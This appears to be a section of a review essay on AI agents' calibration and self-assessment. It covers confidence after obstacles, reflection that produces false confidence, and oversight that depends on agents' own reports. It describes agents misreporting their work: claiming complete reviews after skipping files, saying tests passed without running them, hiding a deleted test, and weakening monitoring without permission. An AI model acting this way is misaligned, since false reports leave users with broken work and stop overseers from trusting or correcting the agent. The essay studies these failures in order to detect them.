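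Models also sometimes stopped out of something like resignation, settling for an answer because they had already spent so long on the problem. In those runs, stopping did not mean the model was confident.

### Ratings of effort

A user can ask a model directly how much it struggled, rather than infer this from its confidence. Of the seven self-ratings that Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected, effort and ability were usually the best predictors of failure. On the harder tasks, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 7 points higher than confidence for proprietary models and 9 points higher for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. But effort also gave the largest improvement when they added one rating at a time to confidence.

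Effort predicted success best on tasks that need reasoning. Confidence and ability were more useful on tasks that mainly need recall, where ease is not evidence of success because a model can produce a wrong date as easily as a right one.

Each model rated its confidence last so that this rating wouldn't influence the others. It could therefore see its own effort rating when it stated its confidence, but it still didn't use all the information in that rating. Confidence was also more often too high. Asking about effort, like asking about possible errors, may help by directing the model toward signs of trouble and away from a general verdict on its work.

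Bhattacharyya and colleagues found some evidence that a model's rating of its effort reflects more than how hard the question looks. Reported effort still helped predict failure after they controlled for the length of the question and answer and for an outside rating of the task's difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, as expected if the rating partly reflects the model's own ability. These results don't show that a model observes its own effort. It might, for instance, have learned which kinds of question models like it tend to get wrong.

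Thinking about effort before starting helped some models decide which questions to skip. On the harder tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28% correctly when it had to answer everything. When it could skip questions, its accuracy on those it answered was 35% if it first reflected on its confidence and 39% if it first reflected on the effort required. For GPT-5.2 mini, the choice between the two made almost no difference. Whatever its instructions, Gemini 3 Flash rarely skipped the questions it would get wrong, even though its ratings before the task were informative.

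### When a cue is evidence

A sign of difficulty is evidence of failure if it appears more often in attempts that fail than in otherwise similar attempts that succeed. A rival answer that the model can't rule out probably meets that test. Signs mislead when something other than real difficulty for the model produces them, such as a prompt that tells it to keep checking, a habit of writing "wait", or a problem that only people find hard. Srinivasan and colleagues found that even real trouble early in a long coding run may be weak evidence that the run will fail.

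The value of a cue also depends on how common it is for that kind of task. For the login bug, three failed test runs justified lowering the estimate from 80% to 40%, because they were much more common in attempts that failed. Suppose that 40% of attempts at harder-looking tasks succeed, and that three failed runs occur in 90% of the successful attempts and 90% of the failed ones. Three failed runs are then no evidence of whether an attempt will succeed, and the estimate should stay at 40%.

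An agent that always halves its estimate after three failed runs would be right about the login bug. On a harder-looking task where E and p are both 0.40, it would state 20%, counting the same difficulty in both its forecast and its final rating. Since that task was exactly as hard as expected, the error would come from judging difficulty in absolute terms, not from surprise.

These studies can't distinguish that mistake from a reaction to surprise, because none of them compares a task's difficulty with the model's forecast. The editing experiment compares reasoning with and without visible struggle, but doesn't record how much struggle the model had expected. The effort ratings measure how hard a task was, but discrepancy attribution depends on whether it was harder than the model had expected. Bhattacharyya and colleagues came close, since their models considered effort before the task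 in one experiment and rated it afterwards in another. If the same model rated the effort of a task before and after doing it, the difference between the two ratings would directly measure surprise.

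## Self-correction after an obstacle

When the agent repairing the login bug fails three test runs and passes the fourth, it seems to have solved the problem. How much confidence it should regain depends on whether its last change fixed the bug or only made the test pass.

Self-verification means judging whether an answer is right, and self-correction means changing it. A model can do one without the other. It may recognise that a patch is wrong but fail to produce a better one, or it may replace a wrong answer with a right one by luck, with equal confidence in both. The source of the feedback also matters. A failed test or a reviewer's comment is external feedback, whereas intrinsic self-correction relies only on the model's own judgment.

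### Second thoughts without new information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again. After two reviews, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on school mathematics and from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, which prevented models from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

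When told which of its answers were wrong, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But each question has five options, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would fix half its errors in two more attempts and reach 87.9%. Nearly all of the gain could therefore have come from being told which answers were wrong. Huang and colleagues concluded that the basic problem was that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning.

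Newer reasoning models check their answers without prompting, but the checks seldom change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems and identified the reflections, where a model had reached an answer and kept reasoning. Over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

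The 2% figure understates the models' ability to correct their errors, because many first answers were already right. If 70% of first answers are right, a gain of 3 percentage points means that reflection fixed a net 10% of the wrong ones. That is still a small share, and *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format.

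A check that nearly always confirms the answer should hardly affect confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model's check approves 98% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. After the answer passes, its chance of being right is

0.6 × 0.98 / (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.61

A model that now states 90% has treated its own agreement with itself as strong evidence.

Pointing out a model's error helps less the longer the model has been working. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted messages into the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to tell it about errors it had made early on. While the model was still on its first solution, it really corrected the error 67.1% of the time and made a "fake correction" 32.4% of the time, changing the wording but continuing with the same faulty logic. Once it had moved on to alternative solutions, it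 made fake corrections 64.2% of the time and refused to correct the error 31.1% of the time, which leaves about 5% for real corrections. A model that rereads its fake correction could easily conclude that it has overcome the obstacle.

Reconsidering works better when a model is uncertain. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million pieces of reasoning by small models. The models changed their approach midway in about 6% of them, and accuracy was usually lower when they did, although hard problems could explain both. But prompting the models to reconsider when their output was most uncertain raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 8.4 points. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) also improved results on competition mathematics by starting guided reflection when confidence was low.

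More capable models won't necessarily be better at correcting themselves. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models fix a larger share of their own mistakes than stronger models. A strong model avoids the easy mistakes, so the ones it makes are harder to find.

### How reflection can make a failing run confident

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes an agent reflect whenever it is unsure, and tracked how the agent's confidence changed. They tested it on household tasks in ALFWorld and on a simulated online shop.

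At each step, the agent proposes an action, rates its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts. The agent carries out the action if the rating reaches a threshold (0.85 by default). Otherwise, the system holds the action back and asks the model to address those doubts. The model writes three new proposals and can revise each up to three times while its confidence stays below the threshold. The system then adds up the ratings of proposals that recommend the same action and chooses the action with the highest total.

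Zhang and colleagues describe three typical results:

- Most successful runs began with confidence above 0.9. Reflection confirmed the plan, and the rating had little room to rise.
- Other successful runs began at about 0.6 to 0.8. The model found a real gap in its plan, fixed it and became about 0.3 more confident.
- Some failing runs began with low confidence. The model invented a plausible but wrong solution and adopted it with high confidence, going, for example, from 0.5 to 0.9.

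They call the last pattern "delusional confirmation" but don't count how often it occurred. Because of it, confidence often rose more in failing runs than in successful ones.

A rating that rises more during reflection doesn't necessarily end up higher. If reflection raises the rating of a success from 0.95 to 0.98 and that of a failure from 0.5 to 0.9, the success still ranks higher. But a user who checks only work rated below 0.7 would no longer catch the failure.

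The procedure also pushes ratings up because the model can keep revising until its confidence passes a threshold. If each revision had a 40% chance of passing regardless of its quality, 78% of proposals would pass within three revisions. In a test of several thresholds, confidence rose in 91.5% to 99.5% of reflections. Because confidence almost always rose, a rise was weak evidence that the new plan was better.

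The rises in confidence may have been justified, even in failing runs. The agent was rating a new plan, which may have been better than the one it had doubted. The rating also covered only the current step, so an agent could rightly become more confident about opening a cupboard and later fail because it picked up the wrong object.

To see what reflection added, the researchers tested it separately from another part of the system, which keeps the agent's earlier ratings and doubts in its history. The baseline agent did neither. These are the ALFWorld results, with ECE and AUROC based on the last rating in each run:

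| | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.6% | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Keeps its doubts, no reflection | 65.7% | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Reflects, doesn't keep its doubts | 72.9% | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Both | 74.3% | 0.17 | 0.97 |

Adding reflection to an agent that kept its doubts raised its success rate by almost 9 points but worsened its calibration, which is consistent with delusional confirmation. The final ratings still ranked successes above failures very well, so the invented solutions can't have erased most of the difference between good and bad runs. In the online shop, adding reflection barely changed the calibration error (0.185 without it and 0.188 with it).

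The percentages for individual outcomes match whole numbers of runs on the 140 household tasks. The full system succeeded on 20 tasks that the baseline failed (39% of the baseline's failures) and failed on 5 that the baseline solved (6% of its successes). In one of those 5 runs, the agent correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly below the threshold. When asked to reflect, it raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, searched a drawer and ran out of steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models sometimes treat the request to reflect as a sign that they were wrong.

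So reflection can produce both unjustified confidence and unjustified doubt. Without a forecast made before the task, we can't tell whether an agent whose confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 is returning to its original optimism or trusts any plan that seems to address its objections.

### Getting past an obstacle and finishing the task

An agent that overcomes an obstacle can reasonably become more confident than it was at the start. Suppose a task has two parts and the agent has an 80% chance of getting each right, so its chance of success is 64%. It gets stuck on the first part, then finds a workaround. If the workaround is certain to be correct, only the second part can still go wrong, and the chance of success rises to 80%. If the workaround has a 60% chance of being correct, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. A rating of 95% would be too high in both cases, because overcoming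 the obstacle still leaves a 20% chance of getting the second part wrong.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) measured how often agents recover from real errors. The study identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs where agents built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 used websites and desktop applications. An error counted as recovered if the agent resolved it without outside help, for example by noticing that it had typed an airport code into the address bar and going back to the right page. Agents recovered from 55% of errors in desktop runs and 33% in web runs, typically within two or three steps.

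The researchers then looked at errors that came after the agent had recovered from an earlier one. Agents recovered from 56.8% of these later errors overall, 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were of different types. This suggests that overcoming an obstacle is a good sign for similar obstacles but little evidence about other kinds.

But the 76.0% doesn't show that agents learned from the first recovery, because some types of error are easy to fix, and an error the agent has already fixed is more likely to be one of them. The study's overall recovery rate was 52%, so 56.8% is only slightly better than usual and 47.5% is slightly worse. Repeating a mistake is also not encouraging, even if the agent fixes it both times.

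Whether the agent finishes the task depends much more on whether any errors remain unresolved. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. An agent that recovers from one error but not another is therefore no more likely to succeed than an agent that never recovers. This comparison may understate the value of a recovery, because a run with partial recovery contains at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may contain only one.

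An agent usually can't tell which of these groups it is in, because it may have fixed every error it noticed but missed another. Of the runs in which agents recovered from every error the researchers had identified, 40% still failed, so a final rating of 95% would usually be far too high. Some recoveries also involve no noticeable surprise. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, ordinary work on the task happened to resolve the error, and the record showed no point at which the agent recognised it.

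Duan and colleagues didn't ask the agents to rate their own success. If they had, they could have compared ratings from runs with partial recovery and runs with none. Agents succeeded about equally often in both, so higher ratings after partial recovery would suggest that agents mistake getting past an obstacle for progress on the whole task. Research agents that change their line of search raise a similar question, although their ratings become more accurate after the last change.

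### Confidence after a counter-argument

In debates, models can become more confident after seeing objections to their position. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, each model privately rated its chance of winning. Since one side must lose, the two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50% after every speech. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended by rating their chance of winning at 75% or higher.

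Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves.

| Debates between copies of one model | After opening | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Told the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Also told the odds were exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

This is close to the test of surprise needed for agents, because it changes the models' expectations while keeping their real chances the same. The gap between the two versions was 14 points at the start and 18 at the end, so the earlier calculation would give w = 1.3, a very strong pull toward expectation. However, the instruction also changed what the models knew, and we can't separate the effect of that knowledge from a lingering effect of their forecasts. The stated odds remain true and visible throughout the debate, so a model should use them in its final rating as well as its first.

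In another version, models again debated copies of themselves but were told that the opponent was highly skilled. Their opening confidence was 63.9%, almost the same as without the warning, but it then rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1. Expecting a harder debate seems to have made them react more cautiously without lowering their opening forecasts. Telling models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about 3 points. Similarly, instructions to look for bugs lowered coding reviewers' ratings in the study by Kaddour and colleagues.

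Groups of agents that discuss a question also tend to become more confident, whether or not they are right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. Confidence also rose after an agent changed its answer, even if the final answer was wrong. Wrong answers ended with confidence near 90%, slightly below right answers, so here, as with the household agents, the larger rise didn't mean a higher final rating.

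### Models that give criticism too much weight

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite reaction to disagreement. The main model tested, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, read advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy, and then chose again. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities.

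Because the adviser's accuracy is known, Bayes' rule gives the right response. If the model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.6 times as much as it should have. In this example, that would take its confidence from 80% to about 37%, enough to make it switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma raised its confidence by only about 1.1 times as much as it should have.

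Showing the model its own first answer had a large effect in the other direction. The table lists how far the model's confidence in that answer was above or below the level justified by the advice and its initial confidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | +21 points |
| Agrees | +5 points | +9 points |
| Disagrees | −30 points | +9 points |

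With no advice, seeing its earlier answer made the model 21 points too confident. When the adviser disagreed, the model switched its answer 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible. When the researchers replaced its first answer on an easy task with an obviously wrong one, the model usually changed it, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

These errors can partly cancel. When the model could see its answer and an adviser disagreed, its final confidence was only 9 points too high, even though it gave the criticism about twice the weight it should have. An agent could likewise overreact to a failed test and cling to its earlier plan, yet give itself a rating that looks reasonable.

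Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six open models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in identical answers from a user. Confidence was up to 26% higher for their own answers. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it came from the model.

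This may help explain why criticism raised confidence in the debates and lowered it on the latitude questions. A debater had to defend its assigned side and had just written a new speech when it rated its chances. Gemma read the criticism and chose again immediately, without writing a defence. An agent may be like Gemma just after a test fails, and more like the debater once it has written a repair. If so, its confidence would fall too far at first and recover too much after the repair.

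Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on agents. Researchers could ask an agent to rate its confidence in success right after a failure and again after the repair, before it runs any new test. In half the runs, they could present the repair as another agent's work. If the second rating rises less in those runs, part of the agent's recovered confidence comes from seeing the repair as its own.

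## Oversight that relies on an agent's own report

An agent's confidence after a repair matters most when a person or another program acts on it. During a run, a low self-rating can trigger an early stop or a request for human help. Afterwards, a high self-rating can let the work through without review, which Kaddour and colleagues call dangerous when the ratings are poorly calibrated. Reviewers use the agent's closing summary to decide what to check. Yang, He and colleagues note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) that when a job spans several sessions, the next agent also depends on records of what the last one did. Researchers also use self-ratings to score a model's reliability.

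### How surprise shifts the bar for acceptance

Suppose a company accepts every patch that the agent gives at least a 70% chance of working. If surprise has no effect and the agent has no general optimism, every accepted patch has a warranted chance of at least 70%. If surprise does affect the rating, the formula c = p + w(E − p) gives the lowest warranted chance that can pass:

p = (0.7 − wE) / (1 − w)

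| | Agent expected an easy job (E = 0.9) | Agent expected a hard job (E = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of surprise (w = 0) | 70% | 70% |
| Pull toward expectation (w = 0.5) | 50% | 100% |
| Overreaction (w = −0.5) | 77% | 60% |

If an agent's estimate of its own success is biased toward what it expected before starting, a patch for a task it expected to be easy can pass without review despite having only an even chance of working. A review rule based on that estimate therefore misses failures on tasks that turned out harder than expected. It also sends nearly every patch for a task the agent expected to be hard to a reviewer, however well the work went.

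Overreaction causes the opposite errors. If the agent expected an easy job and had to struggle, a patch with a 75% chance of working goes to review. If it expected a hard job that went smoothly, a patch with a 65% chance passes without review. Some failed patches from smooth runs would pass anyway, because a run with a false confirmation may contain no sign of trouble. Overreaction makes this worse by using up reviewers' time on sound work that was hard to do.

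Rules for stopping a run early have the same weakness. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude's average rating three-quarters of the way through a run was 17%, and it was no higher in the runs that went on to succeed. A rule that stopped every run rated below 30% at that point would probably have ended most of the successful ones.

### Accepting patches rated at 70% or more

The three models in that study solved an average of 28% of their tasks, so 72 of 100 typical patches would be bad. Ordinary reviewers rated 72% of bad patches at 70% or higher, and reviewers told to find bugs did so for 45% of them.

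| Of 100 patches | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|
| Bad patches accepted | 52 | 32 |
| Bad patches sent to a person | 20 | 40 |
| Bad share of accepted patches, if all 28 good ones pass | 65% | 53% |
| Bad share of accepted patches, if 20 good ones pass | 72% | 62% |

Even if every good patch passed, most accepted patches would be bad under either kind of review. If only 20 good patches passed ordinary review, 72% of accepted patches would be bad, the same share as with no review. Requiring a higher rating for acceptance would send more patches to people, but it would hold back good and bad patches at similar rates because the ratings barely distinguish them.

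The bug-finding reviews would cost about $29 more per 100 patches at the study's prices, or roughly $1.45 for each additional bad patch they held back. That is cheap if a bad patch takes a developer even a few minutes to handle, although the stricter reviews would also hold back some good patches.

The reviewers had not seen a forecast, so the example can't show how many of the 52 mistakes surprise would cause. It shows how overly high ratings harm a user, whatever the reason for them.

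### A reliability score that asks about errors

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on consistency, robustness and predictability. The models answered 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and handled 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After each task, the agent saw its full conversation history and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The predictability score is one minus the Brier score of these ratings and makes up a third of the overall reliability score.

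The prompt lists several things for the agent to consider, such as whether it completed every step or checked more than one source. Both versions include the question "Did you encounter any errors or failures during execution?", and the customer-service version puts it first. If the software can't read a number in the agent's reply, it estimates confidence from the number of errors in the run.

The question directs the agent's attention to difficulty it encountered, whether or not it overcame it. Suppose an agent tries to change a flight, gets an error because it wrote the date in the wrong format, then corrects the date and makes the change. It might have rated its success at 90%, but after considering the error it says 60%. The squared error of its rating rises from 0.01 to 0.16. If the agent solved every task and lowered its rating this way each time, its predictability would fall from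 0.99 to 0.84 and its overall reliability by 0.05, even though its work would be the same.

The question could also improve the ratings on tasks where errors are evidence of failure. In the customer-service runs, however, the most common rule violations were incorrect charges and refunds, and a wrong refund may not produce an error message. An agent that took the absence of error messages as a good sign would rate such a run too high.

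The fallback goes further and replaces the agent's judgment with a measure of how much difficulty it encountered. It is probably rarely needed, since agents are prompted to reply with only a number. But anyone using these data to study surprise would have to exclude runs that used the fallback, because its formula lowers confidence as errors increase.

The other questions in the prompt make it hard to tell how much the question about errors matters. Researchers could measure its effect by omitting it from half the runs. They could also use the study's robustness test, in which software makes 20% of tool calls fail, and compare the confidence of agents that succeeded with and without these faults. However, the published procedure retries each failed call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent, and a useful test would need more faults.

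Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because ordinary users of the leading models can't see their internal activations, and a separate judge adds cost and delay. They found that calibration had improved in recent models, especially Claude models, while discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Some apparent overconfidence came from errors in τ-bench. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, and leaving those tasks out improved calibration more than it improved any other part of the score.

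### Final reports that hide unfinished work

Most users get a written report instead of a percentage. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench to compare such reports with what agents did. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed collections of files for five jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files fitted within every model's context window, and the researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

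Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final report was misleading. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which show how the gaps could harm a user.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32% |
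| Missed files and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 77% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, so an honest report wasn't a sign of better work. But the user could tell from it that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that doing a tedious job properly takes more effort as the job grows, while claiming to have done it still takes little. That would make false claims more common on harder jobs even if agents judged their work perfectly. Within these jobs, however, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. A habit of ending with such a claim would explain this better than a judgment that depends on how the work went.

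Requiring six of the models to delegate work to subagents didn't solve the problem. The models covered every file more often, but between 83% and 100% of their incomplete reviews, depending on the model, were still misleading.

These rates apply to demanding jobs. The researchers made the collections large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could bias comparisons between different companies' models.

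Severe cases are much rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research organisation. Severe overselling, meaning false claims of success that were flagrant or had serious consequences, occurred in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents, and in 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. Severe cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission occurred in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's.

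Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, but found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports. Most of the difference probably comes from what the studies counted. Zhang's 1.8% covers only severe cases, while Yang and colleagues would count a report that gave the wrong number of items on a to-do list. Neither figure shows whether false claims were more common when a task proved harder than the agent expected.

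### Reports that resemble an abandoned plan

A third study of SWE-chat, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), comes closer to the question of surprise. It compared what agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions. It converted each plan, action log and final report into a sequence of actions, each classed as one of six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

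Their "repair index" is the share of the report's steps that appear in order in the plan, minus the share that appear in order in the log. A positive index means that the report matches the plan better than it matches the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and edits one, never runs the tests, and reports all three planned steps. All three reported steps appear in the plan but only two appear in the log, so the index is 1 minus 2/3, or about 0.33.

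Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back toward the plan when agents abandon it. That would resemble a pull toward expectation, but it concerns which steps the agent took, not whether it succeeded.

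Part of the correlation follows from how they defined the index. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan. Anything the report shares with the plan must then also appear in the log, so the index can't be positive. More generally,

index ≤ D × (steps in the plan / steps in the report)

where D is the share of planned steps that are missing from the log or out of order. The highest possible index therefore rises as the agent departs from its plan, and even reports written without regard to the plan could produce a positive correlation. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove the limit. A better comparison would replace each plan with one from another session that differs from the log by the same amount.

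They also tried to measure how often claims in the reports lacked support, using a language model to judge the claims that simple rules couldn't settle. This measure failed validation. On 99 claims that the researchers also coded by hand, the model labeled 67% as supported, while the researchers labeled 36% as supported. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of claims were unsupported. In one case the researchers caught by hand, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files but never running them.

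Developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code later if the agent had strayed from its plan, so straying was not a sign of bad work either. The reports would give a user little idea of how a task had gone, because they mentioned only about one in eleven of the agent's actions.

### Misjudging success and misreporting it

An agent may give a false report because it misjudged its work, or because it judged the work correctly and reported something else. Surprise, as the term is used here, concerns the agent's judgment.

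In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. Nothing in their account suggests that the agent had noticed, so it probably misjudged its work.

Zhang gives an example that looks more like misreporting. An agent had to convert a set of integration tests and deleted one that it couldn't get to work. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but in its summary it told the user that it had converted the tests and didn't mention the deletion.

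A false report can look like a judgment pulled toward what the agent expected. Suppose the agent repairing the login bug expects an 80% chance of success, and after three failed tests its estimate correctly falls to 40%. If it still tells the user that it has fixed the bug, a researcher who sees only the final report can't tell it apart from an agent whose estimate never fell.

Deliberate misreporting can't account for all the high ratings in earlier studies. Barkan and colleagues told agents they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their success, yet most remained overconfident. The OverclaimBench results are harder to classify, because an agent's records show which files it opened, but an agent that wrongly claims to have read every file may have lost track. Smyth and colleagues chose to define overclaiming without reference to intent.

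They offer two explanations for how training could produce it. The first is that graders may reward a convincing summary without checking the work, so models learn to claim completion. The second is that the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did what they claimed, so training never taught them the difference between finishing a task and saying they had finished it. If the second explanation is right, false claims should be most common on tasks more demanding than those in training, regardless of what the agent forecast.

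To test whether a false report of success comes from misjudging or misreporting, researchers could copy the run just before the final report and ask the copy how likely it is that the work succeeded, with a reward for accuracy. If the copy says 40% and the original tells the user that the bug is gone, the agent misreported. If both are confident, the agent probably misjudged its work, although the copy could also be repeating a claim that the model knows is false.

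### Checking the result and checking the report

A check of the final state catches both kinds of error because it doesn't depend on what the agent judged or said. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compared agents' closing claims with the records the agents were supposed to change. In airline and retail support, 45–48% of failures ended in a false claim of success. In telecom support, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% did. But telecom support is only one type of task and differs from the others in several ways, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap.

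The check must also cover what the agent is reporting on. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it covered the previous version of the software, and the new one hadn't started yet. Many tasks also have no complete check, which is why users want a self-assessment.

Another option is to have a second model read the run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judge models with several prompts on the customer-service runs, and none distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges rated runs that closed with confident language as more complete, whether or not the task had succeeded. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges were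 older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better. The classifier depends on the agent's wording, so it may stop working when a new model phrases its reports differently.

Judges seem to do better when they check one claim at a time. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that lists the claims in a report and compares each with the agent's records. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

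This method mainly addresses misreporting. If a website falsely confirms an order and the agent reports that the order went through, the report matches the agent's records, and the detector has no basis for flagging it. The detector can catch a misjudgment only when the records contain evidence against the agent's claim.

Training can target misreporting too. Smyth and colleagues report that after an earlier model, o3, made false claims, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. The training may have had some effect, since nobody tested the same models without it, but it evidently didn't carry over fully to long reviews.

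### Correcting the rating

If an agent is overconfident by a similar amount on every task, recalibration can correct its ratings, but the corrected ratings may still not help decide which work to accept. After rescaling, the GPT reviewers' ratings would mostly be near the 35% success rate, so few patches would reach a 70% threshold and a person would have to check nearly all the patches.

Rescaling the final rating alone can't undo the effect of surprise. With w = 0.5, the agent gave the same 60% rating to the login bug and to the job that proved easier than expected, and any rescaling must treat these two ratings alike. If the forecast is also on record, solving the formula for p separates them:

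p = (c − b − wE) / (1 − w)

This gives 40% for the login bug and 80% for the other job. In practice, nobody knows w, but a company with many completed tasks could fit a curve that predicts success from both the forecast and the final rating. The correction would apply only to similar tasks and models, and it would fail if w were close to 1, because the final rating would then depend almost entirely on the forecast.

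Training on outcomes changes how the agent produces its ratings, but in Hathidara's experiment the agent mainly learned which tasks were hard rather than how a particular attempt was going.

### Reading success from inside the model

Internal probes use an agent's activations, rather than its own report, to predict whether it will succeed. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded the activations of three small coding models while the models worked with a command line, a database and a Python interpreter. In their main method, they averaged the activations at the points where the agent had chosen an action, and trained a simple classifier to predict from that average whether the run would succeed.

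| AUROC over nine combinations of model and environment | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probabilities | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Classifier using visible features of the run | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Activations at the agent's actions | 0.65 | 0.84 |

In every combination, the best AUROC came from either this probe or a related method that tracks how activations change during the run.

Mammen and colleagues trained the probes on actual outcomes, so the probes could correct some misjudgments, and an agent can't change a probe's result by writing a more confident summary. But the researchers didn't compare the probes with the agents' stated confidence, so it isn't clear how much the probes would add to it. They also compared runs of different tasks, so some of the probes' success may come from recognising hard tasks. The models had between 6.7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than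 the leading models. Most users also can't see the leading models' activations, which the probes need.

### Reporting the forecast, the obstacles and the outcome separately

A single rating or a general statement of success mixes what the agent expected, what happened and what it checked. In a more useful report on the login bug, the agent might say that it forecast an 80% chance of success, that three test runs failed before a change to the session code made the fourth pass, that it didn't test expired sessions, and that it now puts the chance at 60%.

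The user could then see that the job had been harder than expected and check whether the last change had fixed the bug. With enough such reports, a company could estimate the effect of surprise and correct for it. The format would help most with misjudgments. An agent that misreports its success could also misreport its obstacles, so someone would still have to compare the report with the records.

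Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review software should link each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and mark claims that have no such action. This would have flagged the agent that reported that tests had passed when it had not run them. It would also allow the list of obstacles to come from the agent's logs rather than its memory.

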